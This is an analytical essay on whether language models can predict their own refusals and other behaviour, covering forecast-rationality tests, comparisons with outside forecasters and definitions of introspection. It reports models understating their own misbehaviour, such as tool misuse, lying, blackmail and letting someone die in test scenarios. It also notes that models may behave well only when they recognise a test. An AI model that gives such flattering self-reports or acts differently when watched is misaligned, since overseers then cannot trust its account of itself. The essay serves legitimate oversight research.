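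Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard formulas. Let $H$ be the share of refusals that the model predicted and $F$ the share of compliances for which it wrongly predicted refusal. Then

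$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac12\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A sensitivity of 0 means that the forecasts contain no information. A negative criterion means that the forecaster predicts refusal more readily than a cutoff at the midpoint would.

### Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts

Gondil reports that Sonnet 4 falsely predicted refusal 60 times and failed to predict 3 refusals, but does not give the full table of forecasts and outcomes. The table below is reconstructed from these error counts and the published sensitivity of 3.51 and criterion of −0.42, and its totals are approximate.

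| Sonnet 4's forecast | Refused | Complied | Total | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, it will refuse | 237 | 60 | 297 | 80% |
| No, it will not | 3 | 600 | 603 | 0.5% |
| Total | 240 | 660 | 900 | 27% |

The reported refusal rates support these totals. Gondil gives rates of 57% for likely harmful requests and 0.3% for borderline ones but doesn't name the model. If these rates are Sonnet 4's, and it refused every clearly harmful request and none of the two safest kinds, it refused about 236 times in all.

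The slope is 0.80 − 0.005, or about 0.79. Its robust standard error is 0.02, or 0.04 if the three wordings of each request are counted as a single observation. The regression test therefore rejects firmly. Manski's condition holds by a wide margin, since 80% is above one half and 0.5% is below it.

However, the condition fails when the borderline requests are considered alone. Sonnet 4's forecasts were wrong for 27 of these 300 requests (9%). If the 0.3% refusal rate is Sonnet 4's own, it refused only one of them, so nearly all of the errors were false predictions of refusal. In that case, it refused at most one in 28 of the borderline requests it had predicted it would refuse. A difference in how bad the two kinds of error are would justify these predictions only if a missed refusal were about 27 times as bad as a false prediction of refusal. Gondil's labels were not in the prompt, so this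 result counts against rationality only to the extent that Sonnet 4 could recognise borderline requests from their text.

A model might make this mistake if it can tell that a request looks harmful but not whether it will refuse. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found evidence of such a gap in a study of clinical requests. While the model was still reading, internal signs of concern about safety appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it refused, but also for all six harmful requests it answered. Signs of refusal mostly appeared only once it started its answer. The sample is tiny, but the pattern fits Sonnet 4's errors, nearly all of which were predictions of refusals that did not happen.

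### Where the cutoff should be

Gondil describes Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as slightly biased towards predicting compliance. But a rational forecaster should lean that way when compliance is more common. If the model refuses a share $r$ of the requests, the cutoff that makes the fewest errors is

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

The share $r$ can be estimated for three of the models by the same kind of reconstruction.

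| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Criterion | Best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 | not recoverable |

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had almost exactly the right cutoffs. Sonnet 4 answered as if it expected to refuse about 80% of the requests, and with the best cutoff it would have made about half as many errors. Gondil suggests that Sonnet 4.5's higher accuracy reflects more explicit knowledge of its own safety policies. On these figures, however, Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less sensitive than Sonnet 4, and its higher accuracy came entirely from a better cutoff.

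This is a more demanding test than Manski's, but it relies on the bell curves and on the mix of requests that Gondil chose. No model could know that mix from a single request, so a model that expected more harmful requests than it got could rationally have used a lower cutoff.

Llama's published figures are inconsistent. Its sensitivity and criterion imply that it wrongly predicted refusal for 22% of the requests it answered. But it was wrong about 31% of the requests it answered in all three wordings, and those were most of the requests it answered. Its true sensitivity was probably lower than the published 3.29, though it clearly predicted refusal too often.

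### Harder topics and mixed responses

Gondil reports that weapons were the hardest topic for every model, with accuracy between 85.6% and 91.9%. This is inconsistent with the study's other figures for two of the four models. GPT-5.2 did worse on hate speech (82.2%) and fraud (84.4%), and Llama's accuracy over all topics was below 85.6%, so it must have done worse on some other topic than on weapons. The Claude models were almost perfect on hate speech, at 98.9% and 100%. Each topic has only 90 forecasts per model, so differences of a few points between topics may be due to chance.

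All four models did much worse on requests they sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Gondil groups requests by observed refusal rate, calling those between 20% and 40% "leaning safe" and those between 60% and 80% "leaning harmful".

| Observed behaviour | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| Leaning safe | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
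| Leaning harmful | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| Harmful | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |

Most of this drop follows from how the requests were grouped. Each request got three responses, and "leaning safe" means that one of the three was a refusal, so always predicting compliance would be right 67% of the time. Always predicting refusal would do equally well on "leaning harmful" requests, where two of the three were refusals. GPT-5.2 was close to this benchmark in both groups. The Claude models beat it by 8 to 12 points on roughly 100 forecasts each, or about two standard errors, which suggests that they could partly predict which wordings they would refuse. Llama fell below it on the leaning-safe requests.

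Gondil also reports that sensitivity falls by 40% to 75% on these mixed requests. GPT-5.2's fell from 1.78 on safe requests to 0.51 on leaning-safe ones. But the safe group contains no refusals, so $H$ is undefined. A common correction adds half a case to every cell of the table, which sets $H$ to 50%. The sensitivity then depends only on false predictions of refusal, and GPT-5.2's 96.4% accuracy gives a value of about 1.8. The published 1.78 is therefore probably a product of the correction, and the drop is not evidence that GPT-5.2 became worse at telling refusals from compliances.

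### Confidence and routing

The confidence ratings could show which yes-or-no forecasts to trust. Gondil proposes a routing system that accepts forecasts with the top rating of 5 and sends the rest to a person. The last column below follows from the other three.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Share rated 5 | Accuracy when rated 5 | Accuracy otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 65.2% | 96.4% | 87% |
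| Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 85.4% | 98.3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 87.0% | 89.8% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 79.1% | 76.3% | 94% |

Routing works well for Sonnet 4.5. A person who reviewed the 15% of forecasts with lower ratings would see about two thirds of its errors. For GPT-5.2, about 80 of its 100 errors had the top rating, so someone reviewing only the lower-rated forecasts would see about a fifth of them. Llama's less confident forecasts were right far more often than its most confident ones.

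Expected calibration error gives the same ranking, with Sonnet 4 (0.048) and GPT-5.2 (0.095) between Sonnet 4.5 and Llama. Sonnet 4.5 would probably score below 98.3% on harder requests, because two thirds of Gondil's requests were borderline or safer, and Sonnet 4, at least, almost never refused those.

### What counts as a refusal

Models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. Gondil counts these partial refusals as refusals in the main results. When only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's barely changes, from 80.0% to 79.7%. Accuracy also falls by at least 15 percentage points for the Claude models.

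Under the new definition, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4 fail Manski's test, which they passed under the original definition with the same forecasts. GPT-5.2 predicted refusal about 350 times and, on the original definition, was right about 305 times. Its loss of 32 points means that at least 289 of those 305 refusals were only partial, so it fully refused less than 5% of the time after predicting refusal. Even if Sonnet 4 lost only 15 points, it fully refused at most about a third of the time after predicting refusal.

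This failure is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because a model can reasonably count a response as a refusal if it declines the main request and offers something else. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, found a continuum between refusing and complying when they labelled ChatGPT's responses by hand. Of the 646 responses they counted as refusals, only 346 rejected the request outright, and 215 answered a related but more acceptable question. Llama may be less affected by this ambiguity because it refuses more bluntly. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that two smaller Llama 3.1 models mostly used a fixed sentence for their bare refusals, while newer models gave more varied refusals with reasons.

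A forecasting prompt should define refusal in the same way as the classifier that labels the responses. Classifiers can also disagree with each other. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), two judge models sorted responses into refusals, partial refusals and compliances, and agreed 89.1% of the time. Gondil checked the classifier on 100 examples and reports full agreement on the clearly safe ones, but did not formally evaluate it on borderline cases. Some of the apparent forecasting errors may therefore be labelling errors.

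### Probabilities against repeated responses

Even with a clear definition, yes-or-no answers reveal little. A model that refuses 55% of the time and one that refuses 99% of the time should both answer yes, so Manski's condition cannot show whether either knows its own rate. Survey researchers faced the same problem. In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966), Juster noted that surveys asking people whether they planned to buy something had a poor record, and he tried asking for probabilities instead. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, reports that economists have increasingly asked for probabilities since the early 1990s. The ordinary regression test applies again when the forecasts are probabilities.

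Collecting several responses to each wording would also make the test more precise. If a model refuses a request 70% of the time, the refusal rate in 20 responses has a standard error of 10 percentage points, compared with 46 for a single response. Larsen collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four small open models, using several temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1, a single response matched the prompt's usual label 90.3% of the time. A forecaster that always predicted the usual label would therefore have been wrong about 10% of the time, close to GPT-5.2's error rate in Gondil's study. The models and prompts differ, so this does not show that GPT-5.2's errors were due to chance, but Gondil's study cannot rule that out because it used only one response per wording.

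No direct replication of Gondil's study on later models appears to have been published. Blandfort and Pawar compared predicted rates with repeated samples for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but for other kinds of behaviour. Jordan (2026) reports a smaller result in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, after asking Claude Opus 5 to write requests that it would find hard. Opus 5 refused 22.5% of these at least once in four attempts, compared with 70% of the requests that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote after seeing examples of what Opus 5 had refused and answered. This gap is weaker evidence that Opus 5 predicts its own refusals poorly than it looks, because the rate for requests written from examples fell to 22.8% when Jordan made them cover a wider range of subjects.

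## Whether a model forecasts itself better than an outsider does

In Gondil's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly predicted whether it would refuse a request 95.7% of the time. An outsider might have done just as well, because AI assistants tend to refuse the same kinds of requests, and someone familiar with this pattern could have guessed most of the outcomes by reading the requests. To find out whether a model knows something about itself that an outsider doesn't, a researcher needs to compare its forecasts with an outsider's forecasts of the same outcomes.

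### Two forecasts in one regression

Comparing the accuracy of the two forecasters is not enough, because the less accurate one may still know something that the other does not. Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, regressed outcomes on both forecasts at once. For self-forecasts, this gives

$$y = a + b_1 f_{\text{self}} + b_2 f_{\text{out}} + u,$$

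which economists call an encompassing regression. If $b_1$ is not zero, the self-forecast contains information that the outside forecast lacks. If $b_2$ is not zero, the self-forecast missed information that the outsider used. If only $b_1$ differs from zero, the self-forecast encompasses the outside forecast, and an overseer who has the first can ignore the second.

If the outsider used only information that the model also had, the outside forecast is one more quantity $z$ in the orthogonality condition, so it cannot predict the errors of a rational self-forecast. The regression should then give $a = 0$, $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$. If the outsider had extra information, such as a record of how other models behaved, a non-zero $b_2$ is not evidence that the model was irrational, though it still helps an overseer decide whom to consult.

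Some studies report a partial correlation instead. It measures how closely the self-forecast and the outcome move together once the outside forecast has explained what it can of each:

$$r_{sy\cdot o} = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{oy}\,r_{so}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{oy}^2)(1-r_{so}^2)}},$$

where $s$, $o$ and $y$ stand for the self-forecast, the outside forecast and the outcome. The partial correlation has the same sign as $b_1$ and is zero exactly when $b_1$ is. Take a self-forecast that correlates with behaviour at 0.24 and an outside forecast that does so at 0.53. If the two forecasts correlate with each other at 0.2, the partial correlation is 0.16. If they correlate at 0.45, it is zero, and the self-forecast adds nothing.

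*Forecast encompassing tests and probability forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2010) develops versions of the test for probability forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses a simple version, which regresses whether a recession occurred on the log-odds of two rival forecasts. The regression is a probit, which keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. It would also suit forecasts of whether a model will refuse a request.

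Correlations carry no information about bias in level. The Mincer–Zarnowitz slope is

$$\beta = r\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_f},$$

where $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of outcomes and forecasts. Adding 30 points to every forecast changes the intercept but neither $r$ nor $\beta$. A low correlation is also compatible with rationality. A rational forecast has $\beta = 1$, so $r = \sigma_f/\sigma_y$, and a forecaster that knows little should give forecasts that hardly vary.

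### Nine behaviours and fifteen ways to predict them

Blandfort and Pawar ran the largest comparison of self-forecasts with outside forecasts. They tested six small or medium-sized models, and they tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total. Each of their nine evaluations measures how often a model shows one behaviour under a range of conditions, such as different exam subjects or airline tasks. A forecasting method predicts this rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A method that gives the same forecast for every condition scores zero.

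The fifteen methods differ in what the forecaster sees, whom the question is about, and whether the forecaster gives a rate or chooses between two situations. The forecaster may see only a description of the situation, the model's measured rates in other conditions, or the exact test items. The question may be about the model itself or about "capable AI agents in general". Some methods don't query the model and instead average the measured behaviour of the other models.

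Measured rates contain chance variation, so even a perfect forecaster would not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation it could reach, called the noise ceiling. They dropped combinations of model and evaluation where the ceiling was below about 0.71 or where behaviour never varied, which left 93 of 108. They used some of the conditions to choose prompts and settings, wrote down thirteen expected results, and then scored the remaining conditions once. Nine results matched what they expected, one matched partly, and three did not match.

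A model can show special knowledge of itself only where it behaves differently from other models. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and $c$ is the noise ceiling, the model-specific share of the reliable variation is $1 - (r_{\text{pool}}/c)^2$. With $r_{\text{pool}} = 0.6$ and $c = 0.9$, this share is 56%. The last three columns of the table give correlations with measured behaviour. In the first two of these columns, the forecasters saw the exact items.

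| Behaviour | Model-specific share | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Giving way to pushback | intermediate | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Lying under pressure | intermediate | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
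| Misusing a tool under pressure | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Handing an airline customer to a human | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Demographic bias in decisions | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Breaking airline policy | 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Blackmail, leaking, letting someone die | not given | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |

The same exam subjects are hard for different models, so a model that predicts its own exam results no better than an outsider does may still know itself well. The comparison is most informative for demographic bias, tool misuse and the airline tasks. Even in those tests, the share of behaviour peculiar to a model is only an upper limit on its possible advantage over an outsider, since it may be impossible for the model to know some of its peculiarities.

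On both airline measures, where there was most to know, asking a model about itself gave a correlation 0.20 higher than asking the generic question. But each model had only seven airline conditions, so each correlation has a standard error of about 0.4. Both measures also come from the same episodes, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour about as well as its own answers did (+0.24 and +0.21).

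### Whose behaviour the answers describe

Averaged over all the evaluations, asking about the model itself was never the best option.

| Forecast | Correlation | Mean error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only, about itself | +0.04 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| Description only, about AI agents in general | +0.16 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Exact items, about itself | +0.24 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Exact items, about AI agents in general | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
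| Exact items, other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | −0.01 | 0.18 |

Seeing the exact items greatly improved the models' forecasts. Once the models had the items, removing the reference to themselves from the question did not measurably worsen the forecasts (difference −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to +0.03).

The score of +0.35 for other models' answers makes self-forecasts look worse than they are, because it averages many models' answers, while a self-forecast comes from only one. Averaging cancels errors. For example, if ten sets of answers each correlate with a model's behaviour at 0.25, and with one another at 0.5, their average will correlate with it at about 0.34. Blandfort and Pawar also compared single models, which is fairer, and found that a model's answers predicted its own behaviour only slightly better than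 they predicted other models' behaviour (correlations of +0.27 and +0.25).

That comparison also addresses an objection to the generic question. A model asked about AI agents in general might consider what it would do itself, so equal accuracy wouldn't show that its self-forecasts are generic. If models did this, their answers should fit their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour, but the fit was only slightly better.

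A model's record of its behaviour was no more useful to that model than to other models. When a model was given its own measured rates in some conditions, its predictions for the remaining conditions had a correlation of +0.19 with the measured rates. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached +0.28 with the same record. Sonnet 4 may just be better at interpreting data, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models make predictions from their own and one another's records. The average correlation was +0.24 when a model used its own record and +0.25 when it used another model's.

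### What self-forecasts add to the outside view

The partial correlations come closest to an encompassing test. When the outside forecast was other models' measured behaviour, direct self-reports added nothing detectable (average partial correlation +0.04, interval −0.06 to +0.14). Self-forecasts made with the exact items added a little, at +0.12 (+0.05 to +0.20). The clearest contributions were on demographic bias, at +0.15 (+0.05 to +0.26), and on giving way to pushback, at +0.21 (+0.06 to +0.35), though Blandfort and Pawar had not specified the pushback result beforehand.

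$b_1$ is probably positive but small when the model sees the items. A partial correlation of 0.12 accounts for about 1.4% of the variation that the outside forecast leaves unexplained. The intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every combination of model and evaluation as independent, although six of the twelve entries come from three models that were each run twice and all twelve share the same conditions.

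A positive $b_1$ need not reflect self-knowledge either. The average behaviour of eleven models cannot capture everything a careful reader would notice in the test items, so a model's answers could add information that any careful reader could supply. Blandfort and Pawar therefore ran a stricter check on the six smaller models. They tested whether the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about AI agents in general predicted how far its behaviour departed from the other models' average. In four versions of the test, the correlation lay between −0.03 and +0.05, and every interval included zero.

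The result depends on which models are used to make the outside forecast. Including close relatives of the target model would improve that forecast and leave less for a self-forecast to add, so Blandfort and Pawar did not use a model's reasoning version to help predict its non-reasoning version. They used public benchmarks, which probably strengthens the negative result, because models may have read about these tests in training, and that should make their own behaviour easier for them to predict.

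### A flattering shift

Forecasts did change when the question named the model itself instead of AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misbehaviour, models' forecasts about themselves were 15 points lower when they saw only a description (interval 11 to 19) and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items (7 to 12). On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they were 7 and 2 points higher, respectively. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory. The difference in temperature between forecasts and behaviour cannot explain these gaps, because they asked both forecasting questions at temperature 0.

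One explanation is that models flatter themselves. Another is that they treat "would you?" as a question about the likelier outcome, even when the prompt asks for a rate. In an experiment on wording, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI agents in general. Rounding to the likelier outcome would lower forecasts of occasional misbehaviour and raise forecasts of exam accuracy, as flattery would. But rounding does not explain the forecasts for scenarios involving blackmail and letting someone die. The models read those scenarios in full and nearly always forecast 0%, although the measured rates of misbehaviour went as high as 85%.

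A lower forecast is not always less accurate. When models given only a description forecast how often they would pick wrong answers that score higher, they were 2 points too low. When asked about AI agents in general, they were 31 points too high. This evaluation adds considerably to the overall shift, which would be about 11 points without it. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI agents in general gave a smaller mean error than asking models about themselves, but a slightly larger mean absolute error. An overseer who switched to the general question would remove much of the understatement, but the typical forecast would be no closer to the truth.

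Blandfort and Pawar's selection of cases also makes the models seem to understate their behaviour more than they do. Every model predicted that it would never misuse a tool, and the average forecast was 42 points too low. That average leaves out the three entries that never misused a tool in the test conditions (GPT-5.5 in both versions and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning), because a correlation can't be calculated for behaviour that doesn't vary. These three forecasts were correct, and including them would reduce the average understatement to about 32 points. However, if those models recognised the situations as tests, they may still misuse tools in real use.

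### Larger models

Blandfort and Pawar found no sign that frontier models predict their own behaviour better than smaller models do. On the four evaluations where both groups had enough variation to score, frontier models' direct self-reports were only 0.02 better. The interval runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so it doesn't rule out an improvement that would be large next to the overall average of 0.04. Across the twelve entries, models with higher exam scores tended to give better self-reports (correlation 0.48, p ≈ 0.12), but with the exact items the correlation was only 0.04.

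Reasoning improved answers to the generic question wherever it improved self-forecasts. This suggests the gains came from better reading of the items and a better idea of how AI assistants behave. Twelve entries are too few to rule out some growth in self-knowledge, and stronger models have appeared since.

### Outsiders that study the model

A more demanding comparison trains an outsider on the target model's past results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's answers. Each was trained on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. The outsider predicted each model's answers as well as the model itself did. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Looking Inward* and found that models predicted themselves better than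 outsiders did. The results differ because the models had to predict different things in the two studies.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from an exam question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's 78.2%, and the paper concludes that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. These figures support that conclusion only weakly, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly and always predicting success would have been about as accurate. Since neither model showed much knowledge of which questions Llama would get right, the comparison reveals little about whether Llama has an advantage in predicting itself.

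An outside model can also use its own abilities to predict whether another model will answer correctly, because models often get the same questions right or wrong. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own internal activity or another model's. Over all questions, both kinds of classifier did about as well. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, using the model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones.

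The result on factual questions is evidence that models have some private information about what they can recall. But it overstates an outsider's disadvantage in practice, because it comes from the questions where the outsider's own chance of success is the most misleading guide to the model's. Finding information inside a model with a classifier also doesn't show that the model can report it.

Explanations provide some evidence that a model does know its own behaviour better than an outsider does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested how well other models could predict a model's behaviour after reading an explanation of one of its answers. The model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But a model writes such an explanation after it has answered, so the advantage may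 not extend to forecasts made beforehand.

### Why refusals look easier to predict

Comparing a model's forecasts with an outsider's removes much of the apparent conflict between Gondil's accuracy figures of 80% to 95.7% and the correlations of 0.04 and 0.24. Gondil did not include an outsider, but a rule based on the harm labels can serve as one. The rule predicts refusal for every request labelled likely or clearly harmful and compliance for all the others. If the published refusal rates are Claude Sonnet 4's, as the last section assumed, the rule is right about 93% of the time, as was Sonnet 4. Both sets of forecasts correlate with Sonnet 4's refusals at about 0.84.

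Sonnet 4 and the rule made different mistakes. Sonnet 4 was wrong on 21% of the likely harmful requests, compared with 43% for the rule, but it was also wrong on 9% of the borderline ones, where the rule was almost never wrong. In an encompassing regression, each would therefore probably add predictive information to the other. Sonnet 4 must have detected differences among the likely harmful requests that a single label cannot express, but another model reading the same requests might have detected them too.

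Other models would predict a model's behaviour better than a label does. *TenetBench* (2026) gave fourteen models 279 requests that conflict with Russian codes of professional ethics. The eleven models that complied with the most requests refused 274 times in total, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused the same request in 92% of those cases. If their refusals had been unrelated to Claude Sonnet 5's, the figure would have been 66%. The models largely agreed on which requests were worst, and differed mainly in how bad a request had to be before they refused it.

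*FalseReject* (2025) found less agreement on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused. Even that overlap may not be far above chance, since two other Claude models in the study refused 58% and 84% of all the prompts.

The range of cases explains much of the remaining difference between the studies' results. Gondil's requests run from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and almost any reader can tell the extremes apart. Among the likely harmful requests alone, the correlation between Sonnet 4's forecasts and its refusals falls to roughly 0.6. Blandfort and Pawar's models had no such extremes and had to say, for example, in which exam subjects they would give way to pushback more often. A refusal also depends mostly on a request that the forecaster can read in full, whereas breaking airline policy depends on a long conversation that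 has not happened yet.

Shared knowledge of how AI assistants behave could therefore explain most of the success on refusals, as well as the weak results elsewhere. But a model could not learn its own threshold for refusing from that knowledge. By the reconstruction in the last section, GPT-5.2 refused about 40% of the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 24%, and each predicted refusal with almost the right cutoff for its own rate. A single assumption about how assistants behave would not have given both models the right cutoff. However, Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 405B predicted refusal far too readily, and two good cutoffs out of four could be luck.

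Gondil gave all four models the same 300 requests, so a proper test is possible with existing data. For each model, the outside forecast would be the other three models' refusal rate on each request, and $b_1$ would show whether the model's own prediction added any information. No one appears to have published that regression.

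## Whether self-forecasts draw on internal states

If a model's forecasts of its own behaviour contain information that no outsider's forecasts do, the model might have got that information by introspection, meaning some kind of access to its own internal states. It might also have learned it from training documents about itself. Researchers disagree about whether language models can introspect, partly because they define introspection differently.

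### A thin and a demanding definition

The thin definition comes from Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In their first example, Google's Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and described a creative process that included reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini cannot do that, so they treat the description as an imitation of human writers. In their second example, Gemini correctly inferred that its temperature was low from how consistent and unadventurous its recent answers had been. They accept this as minimal introspection because the temperature had shaped the text and the text had shaped the report.

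In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the same text. They compare Gemini to a person who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on them while they slept, and concludes that they have a fever. Under their definition, a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

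They also found that the temperature reports were unreliable. Four GPT and Gemini models wrote factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at many different temperatures and then judged whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second experiment, they judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence, and no model did better than chance.

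A model's advantage over outsiders in knowing about itself is called privileged access, but researchers disagree about which methods the outsiders may use. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, require that the information be impossible to recover from the model's inputs and outputs. Taken literally, this rules out privileged access to a refusal rate, because an outsider can run the same request a hundred times and count the refusals. A definition that limits how much computation the outsider may use is more useful for self-forecasts, because it would allow a model to have privileged access to its refusal rate if one forecast were as good as many runs.

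Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add the condition that a model must represent its own internal states as well as use them, for instance by registering that an answer was a guess. They add this because everything a model does uses its internal states. A model that labels a film review as positive relies on its internal representation of the review, but this would not normally be called introspection. The demanding definition requires both privileged access and this second-order representation.

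### Rational forecasts without introspection, and the reverse

A model can pass the regression tests without introspecting in either sense. Suppose a developer trains it on a table of its refusal rates, such as 60% for requests about weapons and 20% for requests about fraud. If the model repeats the right figure for each topic, as an outsider with the table could, the regression will give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and the topic will not predict the errors.

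Now suppose another model has perfect access to its propensity $p$ to refuse each request, but states

$$f = 0.4 + 0.5p.$$

Rearranging gives $p = -0.8 + 2f$, so the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression has an intercept of −0.8 and a slope of 2, and with enough data it rejects rationality. However, the self-forecast would get all the weight in an encompassing regression against the forecast of an outsider who knows only the topic. Recalibrating this model's forecasts would make them match its propensities exactly, but recalibration could not improve the first model's forecasts.

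Evidence about introspection therefore has to come from comparisons with outsiders or from inside the model.

### Training models to predict themselves

In the best-known comparison, Binder and colleagues showed a model a prompt and asked about some property of the response it would give. For example, the model might see "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and have to name the second letter of the country it would write next. They also asked whether a number it gave would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without written reasoning, and the researchers observed its actual response in a separate conversation at temperature 0.

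Before any extra training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models to predict each model, using the same number and mix of examples of its behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with only 31.8%. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% when predicting itself.

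The self-trained models' predictions also reflected how likely their responses were. The researchers sampled predictions and behaviour 20 times per prompt and compared the frequencies. For Llama, on one task about lists of animals, self-prediction training reduced the average gap from 23.0 to 8.7, while an outsider's training reduced it only to 21.3. This is surprising because the training examples contained only each prompt's temperature-0 response, not how often other responses occurred. But the researchers measured calibration from the frequency of repeated predictions, not from probabilities the model stated. Collecting 20 predictions takes about as much computation as collecting 20 of these short responses.

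In a further experiment, the researchers took the GPT-4o model that had been trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. This training included no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where GPT-4o's response changed as a result, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The difference was largest on questions about ethical stance (76% against 24%), but a model that had absorbed Claude's general leanings could have predicted that change without access to its internal states. General leanings would hardly help it predict the second letter of a response, where the difference was smaller but still present (33.8% against 23.7%).

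Binder and colleagues found limits to this ability. Even after training to predict their own behaviour, models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over outsiders in predicting whether a user's hints would sway their answers, and the training did not clearly improve their performance on the Situational Awareness Dataset.

They suggest that the models simulate themselves. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, so the earlier layers might work out the response and the later ones pick out its second letter. This would explain the failures, since a model cannot compose a whole story internally before writing its first word. It would also limit the ability's practical value, because forecasts are most valuable for long or dangerous tasks, and self-simulation would help least with the long ones. For a short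 response, anyone could run the model once instead, with about the same compute and much better accuracy. Read literally, the compute-based definition would therefore exclude this result, although Song, Lederman and colleagues cite it as evidence of privileged access.

### From self-prediction to introspection

The inference from these results to introspection in the demanding sense takes several steps:

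1. After equivalent training, a model predicts its own behaviour better than another model does.
2. The other model had all the evidence that an outsider could use.
3. The model therefore drew on information about itself that outsiders lack.
4. That information was an internal state, and the state caused the prediction.
5. The model represented the state as a state of its own.

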